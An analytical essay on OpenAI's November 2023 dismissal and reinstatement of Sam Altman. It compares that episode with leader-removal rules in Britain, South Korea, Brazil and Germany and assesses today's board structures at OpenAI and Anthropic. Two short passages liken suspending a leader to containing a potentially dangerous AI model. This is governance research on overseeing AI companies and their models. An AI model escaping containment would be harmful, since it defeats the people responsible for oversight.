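People disagree about whether this was a safety intervention. The board belonged to a nonprofit whose mission was to make advanced AI benefit humanity, and Helen Toner, one of the directors, later said Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes. But the law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded that concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products had not caused it. The case is still relevant because a board that removed a leader over a dangerous model would face many of the same problems, and no similar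 case at a leading AI company is as well documented.

### Five days in November

OpenAI's board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the president Greg Brockman, who chaired the board. The three outside directors were Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Under bylaws from 2016, a majority could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting if they consented in writing. Three other directors had left earlier in 2023, so Sutskever and the outside directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman.

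| Date | What the board did | How others responded |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, November 16 | Told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, about the plan | Altman received a text asking him to join a call the next day |
| Friday, November 17 | Dismissed Altman on a video call at about noon, made Murati interim chief executive, and removed Brockman from the board | Brockman and three senior researchers resigned |
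| Saturday, November 18 | Discussed taking Altman back, but missed a deadline to agree | Investors pressed for his return |
| Sunday, November 19 | Replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch | Altman negotiated at OpenAI's offices, and dozens of staff announced that they were leaving |
| Monday, November 20 | Lost Sutskever's support | 745 of about 770 employees threatened to resign unless the board did, and Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs |
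| Tuesday, November 21 | Agreed to reinstate Altman | Altman accepted an inquiry and gave up his board seat for the time being |

Brockman learned of the dismissal within half an hour of Altman, shortly before the public did. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had almost no warning either. The board's announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, but gave no examples. Staff therefore had to decide whether to side with a leader they knew without being able to assess the accusation against him. They also had money at stake, because the dismissal threatened a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion.

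According to Sutskever, directors also spoke that weekend with Anthropic's leaders about merging the two companies and putting Anthropic in charge. He opposed the idea, and the talks soon ended. By the following week, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever had lost their board seats, and D'Angelo remained with two new directors.

### What investigators and witnesses said

A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale on December 8. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings. WilmerHale attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown in trust between him and the old board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances.

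WilmerHale criticised the board for acting on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or giving Altman an opportunity to respond. The directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm nevertheless found that they had acted within their powers.

The review also concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This finding is narrow, because a board can reasonably dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if nothing obliges it to. The review was also limited because the directors who commissioned it had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and because OpenAI released only a summary.

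Sutskever gave more detail under oath in October 2025. He had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of the memo's screenshots and many of its accounts came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked the accounts with several of the people they concerned, including Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. The memo suggested colleagues for the board to interview, but he didn't know whether anyone had interviewed them. He called the process "rushed" and attributed this to the directors' inexperience.

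More testimony came from co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and others of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission. The trial began in federal court in Oakland in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Toner testified by video that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than any single cause, Fortune (2026) reports. Murati, also testifying by video, said that Altman had undermined her and had not always told the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

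Sutskever got much of his information from Murati, so they should not count as independent witnesses. But her testimony suggests that the core of the complaint would have survived a longer inquiry, even if some details had not.

### The board's case for surprise

Toner said in a May 2024 podcast interview that the directors believed Altman would do everything he could to undermine the board and prevent the vote if he suspected anything. They therefore told almost nobody except their lawyers.

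Sutskever had similar fears. He testified that he kept the memo from Altman because Altman would have found a way to make the discussions "disappear". He sent it in a self-deleting email because he worried it might leak. He had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, but thought it impossible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

The directors had some grounds for these fears. In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he had discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and that he had at one point supported the idea. If Altman had won over one of the outside directors as well, he would have had the votes to remove her, which would have ended the majority against him.

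The dismissal needed all four of the votes it received. If each director had an independent 20% chance of changing sides during a notice period, the chance that all four kept their votes would have been only about 41%. Notice periods usually have the problem of warning the target, and the problem is worse when the majority has no votes to spare.

Acting without warning let the board win its vote to dismiss Altman, but it also left the directors without allies. Altman began organising his return only after the dismissal, working from his home in San Francisco with help from outside advisers. The directors had prepared no detailed public explanation and had not secured the support of Microsoft or the senior staff. Sutskever said he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. If the directors had asked a few trusted managers in confidence, they might have discovered their mistake,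 but any of them could have told Altman.

### A notice period

Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, anyone who proposes that shareholders remove a director must tell the company at least 28 days before the shareholders meet, and the company must immediately inform the director. The director can have a written reply sent to shareholders and can speak at the meeting. Shareholders cannot avoid the meeting by signing a written resolution instead.

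The 28-day notice period applies to removing a director from the board. A British board can usually dismiss a chief executive from the job much faster, though it may have to pay compensation. Shareholders can then decide later whether to remove that person as a director. British companies can therefore remove a leader in stages, starting with the authority to run the business.

A 28-day notice period at OpenAI would have left Altman running the company and voting as a director while he fought for his job. He would have had time to lobby each of the four directors, and his allies could have offered compromises that split them. The threats that staff and investors made after his dismissal could also have built up before the vote. The board would most likely not have dismissed him, whether or not dismissal was justified.

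The right to reply might have been more useful than the 28 days. Altman could have answered the specific claims in the memo, and the directors could have checked his answers with Lightcap and the others. Sutskever said the experience taught him the importance of firsthand knowledge. A hearing could have taken place within a day or two, which would have limited the lobbying, though Altman's supporters collected 745 signatures in only three days.

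Nobody can know whether a hearing would have changed a vote. Altman might have cleared up some misunderstandings, or he might have given answers the directors could show were false. In the second case, they would have had a much stronger explanation to offer staff on Friday afternoon.

### A second vote after a week

Support for removing a leader can grow or shrink within a week. South Korea's National Assembly first voted on impeaching President Yoon on December 7, 2024, four days after he declared martial law. The motion needed 200 votes, but most members of his party left the chamber and only 195 members voted, so it failed. Protests continued and more evidence came out about what Yoon had ordered. A week after the first vote, the Assembly impeached him with 204 votes.

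By Monday, Sutskever had apologised for his part in the dismissal at OpenAI and signed the letter calling for the board to resign. If the bylaws had required the same six directors to hold a confirming vote on November 24, they would probably have tied three to three, and the dismissal would have failed. If Altman and Brockman had been unable to vote, it would have passed three to one. The rule on who may vote could therefore have mattered more than the length of the wait.

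Neither result would have settled whether Altman deserved to be dismissed. Sutskever changed sides after seeing how staff reacted, but a staff revolt is evidence of the damage a dismissal will do, not of whether the leader misled the board. If the board had kept the first vote secret for a week before holding the second, it would not have seen that reaction. It would also have struggled to hide the first vote from Altman and Brockman, who were entitled to attend board meetings.

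If the first vote had been public, a second vote might have given the directors a better way to retreat. They could have let the dismissal lapse and kept their seats, leaving OpenAI with a board still willing to challenge its chief executive. But Altman might not have accepted this, since he had repeatedly insisted that those who voted against him resign. The same four directors would also probably have repeated any mistake in the memo, unless somebody had used the week to investigate.

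### Paid suspension during an inquiry

Some constitutions suspend an impeached president's powers until the trial is over. In South Korea, the National Assembly must vote on an impeachment motion between 24 and 72 hours after receiving it, or the motion lapses. If two thirds of all members support the motion, the president immediately loses the power to govern, and the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove the president permanently.

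In South Korea, the National Assembly can quickly suspend a president by impeachment, but the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove the president from office. In 2004, President Roh Moo-hyun spent 63 days without power before the court restored him. It found that he had broken election law, but not seriously enough to justify removal. President Yoon Suk Yeol spent 111 days without power before the court removed him in April 2025.

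Brazil does something similar but limits the suspension to 180 days. A president loses power when the Senate opens an impeachment trial. If the Senate has not finished within 180 days, the president resumes work while the trial continues. This prevents a slow trial from turning a suspension into a removal without a verdict. In the United States, an impeached president keeps full power during the trial.

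On November 17, OpenAI's board could have put Altman on paid leave, named an acting chief executive and hired WilmerHale to investigate. The announcement would have been less final, so staff could have waited for the findings before deciding whether to leave. Altman would have had a hearing, and the directors could have checked the memo without working in secret. WilmerHale's actual review took about three months, a long time for a fast-moving company to go without a permanent leader, but interviewing the people named in the memo might have taken only a week or two.

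Suspension contains a leader less effectively than quarantine contains a model. Engineers can restrict access to a model's weights, but Altman's influence came from his relationships with staff and investors, whom he could still reach by phone. A contract could forbid a suspended executive from lobbying employees and make a breach grounds for dismissal, but it would be much harder to stop friends and investors from lobbying on the executive's behalf.

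Suppose that waiting a week before dismissing a suspended leader has the same expected gain (15) and expected loss (2.45) as in the earlier example of the contained model. Suppose also that the leader may use the week to escape a justified dismissal, and that this would do as much harm as wrongly dismissing a good leader. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the chance of escape is below about 18%. Altman's supporters reversed his completed dismissal in five days, so the chance in his case was probably higher.

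The choice of acting leader can also undermine a suspension. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, then took his job, and within two days was working to bring him back. In South Korea, less than two weeks after impeaching Yoon, the Assembly impeached the acting president, whom the court later reinstated. Both sides are more likely to accept an acting leader who has taken no part in the dispute.

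### A successor first

Germany's parliament can dismiss the chancellor only by electing a replacement. Article 67 of the constitution requires a majority of all members to vote for the successor, and at least 48 hours must pass between the motion and the vote. Germany adopted the rule because parties in the Weimar Republic of 1919–33 could combine to bring down a government without agreeing on a successor.

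Opponents have twice tried to remove a German chancellor through a constructive vote of no confidence. Helmut Kohl replaced Helmut Schmidt this way in 1982, but Rainer Barzel fell two votes short of replacing Willy Brandt in 1972. It later emerged that East Germany's secret police had paid at least one opposition member not to support Barzel. An announced vote with a narrow margin is an obvious target for bribery, even with only a few days' notice.

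OpenAI's board did not have a committed successor to Altman. After Murati, its interim choice, began working for his return, the directors looked elsewhere. Two technology executives, Nat Friedman and Alexandr Wang, reportedly turned them down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also refused a merger of the two companies. Shear accepted the job but held it for only about two days.

If the directors had needed a committed successor before dismissing Altman, they would have discovered some of this earlier. They might have dropped the plan or waited until they had someone staff would follow. But any candidate they approached could have warned Altman. The requirement would also give a chief executive a reason to drive out capable deputies, since a board with nobody to promote could not remove the chief executive.

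A board can avoid most of the secrecy problem by choosing an emergency successor every year, when no dispute is under way, so that it doesn't have to approach anyone during one. It still couldn't be sure of the successor's loyalty in a crisis, because someone who accepts the role in a quiet year may not know whom they would replace or why.

### Protection from haste or protection for the leader?

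Most of these rules protect against haste by giving the people deciding more information or more time to think. They also protect the incumbent by making removal harder even after those people have thought carefully.

| Rule | Protection against haste | Protection for the incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| 28 days' notice and a right to reply, UK | Shareholders hear the other side before voting | The director keeps the seat and can lobby for a month |
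| Suspension and trial, South Korea | A court examines the evidence after the Assembly has voted | Impeachment needs two thirds of all members |
| Suspension for up to 180 days, Brazil | The Senate has months to hear the case | The president resumes work if the Senate is slow |
| 48 hours' notice and a named successor, Germany | Members have two days to think, and know who will take over | Opponents who cannot agree on a successor cannot remove the chancellor |

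A hearing mainly protects against haste, because it can expose a mistake without giving the leader a veto. Leaving the leader in charge until the hearing adds little information and gives them more ways to resist, so a company can suspend the leader first and hold the hearing within days. The successor rule mainly protects the incumbent, though it also prevents the confusion of having three chief executives in one weekend.

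### OpenAI's rules today

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Delaware law normally lets a board dismiss a chief executive at any time by majority vote, without notice or a hearing, unless the company's own rules require them. In 2014, the state's Supreme Court ruled on the dismissal of Eldon Klaassen, the founder of the software company Allegro, which his fellow directors had planned in secret. The court held that directors are not entitled to advance notice of what a regular board meeting will discuss. A director deceived by the others might be able to get the decision overturned, but Klaassen had gone along with his dismissal for too long before objecting.

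OpenAI has changed its structure since 2023. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). If the company's directors refused to dismiss a chief executive who needed to be removed, the Foundation could replace them with directors who would.

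This second check is weaker than it appears because many of the same people sit on both boards. Directors who had refused to act at the company would have to reverse their own decision at the Foundation. Exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote. They can bring an independent view to the Foundation, but they cannot outvote everyone else.

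The overlap also affects directors' incentives. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard for directors in this position "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". A chief executive who has made the company very valuable would be especially hard to dismiss over a danger that nobody has yet seen.

After the WilmerHale review, OpenAI adopted new governance guidelines, a stronger policy on conflicts of interest and an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. The hotline addresses one problem from 2023 by letting employees raise concerns without sending a director a disappearing email. It does not guarantee that anyone will check those concerns before the board votes, and the main reforms OpenAI listed did not include a hearing for an executive facing dismissal.

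### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic divides control of its board between two groups, each holding a single special share, according to its October 2026 filing to go public (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. The company's seven co-founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on almost everything else, including the election of the remaining directors. The public can buy shares but cannot outvote the founders.

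| | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Up to five trustees | A majority of the seven co-founders |
| Board seats it controls | Four of seven | Three of seven |
| If its members cannot agree | The seats stay as they are | The founders' share follows the public shareholders' votes |
| When its power ends | No set date | When fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days |

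The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They would have to rely on the directors they had chosen, or replace those directors.

Four votes are enough to dismiss the chief executive when the board is full, but in October one of the trust's four seats was vacant. If the trust's three remaining directors had voted to dismiss Dario Amodei and the other three directors had voted against it, the vote would have been tied. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the rules in force before the company went public let the chief executive break a tie. Read literally, this rule would have let Amodei decide whether to keep his own job, though a court might not have accepted that. Filling the vacancy removes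 the problem, provided the new director is willing to vote against the founders.

The trust's power to choose its fourth director has limits. *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes a rule for one "designated" seat. If the board's nominating committee rejects the trust's choice for that seat, or its attempt to remove the director without alleging misconduct, Anthropic's employees decide by vote. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, sits on the nominating committee.

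Suppose the trust concludes that Amodei must be removed, but the designated director disagrees. The trust would have to replace that director to get a fourth vote, and the nominating committee could send the question to the staff. At OpenAI, about 97% of employees sided with the chief executive. Employees may know a leader's faults better than the trustees do, but they also own shares whose value may depend on the leader staying. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

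The earlier approval rates of 90% for justified actions and 20% for unjustified ones give a rough idea of how this affects removals. A board of seven independent directors would approve 99.7% of justified removals by majority vote and 3.3% of unjustified ones. If the three directors chosen by the founders always oppose removal, the other four must all agree, so the board would approve only about 66% of justified removals and 0.2% of unjustified ones.

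The structure therefore adds a little protection for a good chief executive but much more for a bad one. However, the founders might not always vote as a bloc. They could be the first to notice that one of them had become dangerous, and four of the seven could use their share to remove that person from the board.

Dismissing Amodei as chief executive would not automatically remove him as a director. He could stay on the board, vote on his successor's plans and speak to his allies among the staff. A complete removal could therefore require both the board and the founders to act. British law has allowed stronger protection for a director. In 1970, the House of Lords upheld a company's rule that tripled a director's votes on any motion to remove him, so he defeated his two sisters although they held two thirds of the shares.

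The 90-day period in Anthropic's rules is a different kind of safeguard, which would give several founders who walked out during a dispute time to reconsider or return. The founders' voting share would last until the number remaining at the company had been below three for 90 days. This would do little for a single founder whom the board had dismissed, since as many as six others would remain.

According to KSL, after the founders' share expires, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This makes a hostile takeover harder. It could also slow attempts by shareholders to replace directors who were protecting a failing leader, though the trust would still choose most of the board.

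Much then depends on the trustees. The law professor Kevin Frazier, quoted by Stokel-Walker, calls them "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, and the trustees now fill their own vacancies. In October, they were a global health executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. They should be good at recognising fraud or incompetence, but might find it harder to judge a technical warning that the chief executive's own experts disputed.

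A justified removal is legally possible at both Anthropic and OpenAI, as it was at OpenAI in 2023. The bylaws gave OpenAI's board all the power it needed then, but the removal failed because employees threatened to leave. Anthropic's employees might get a formal vote on who sits on the board before a dismissal. OpenAI's employees have no such vote, but they could threaten to leave again.
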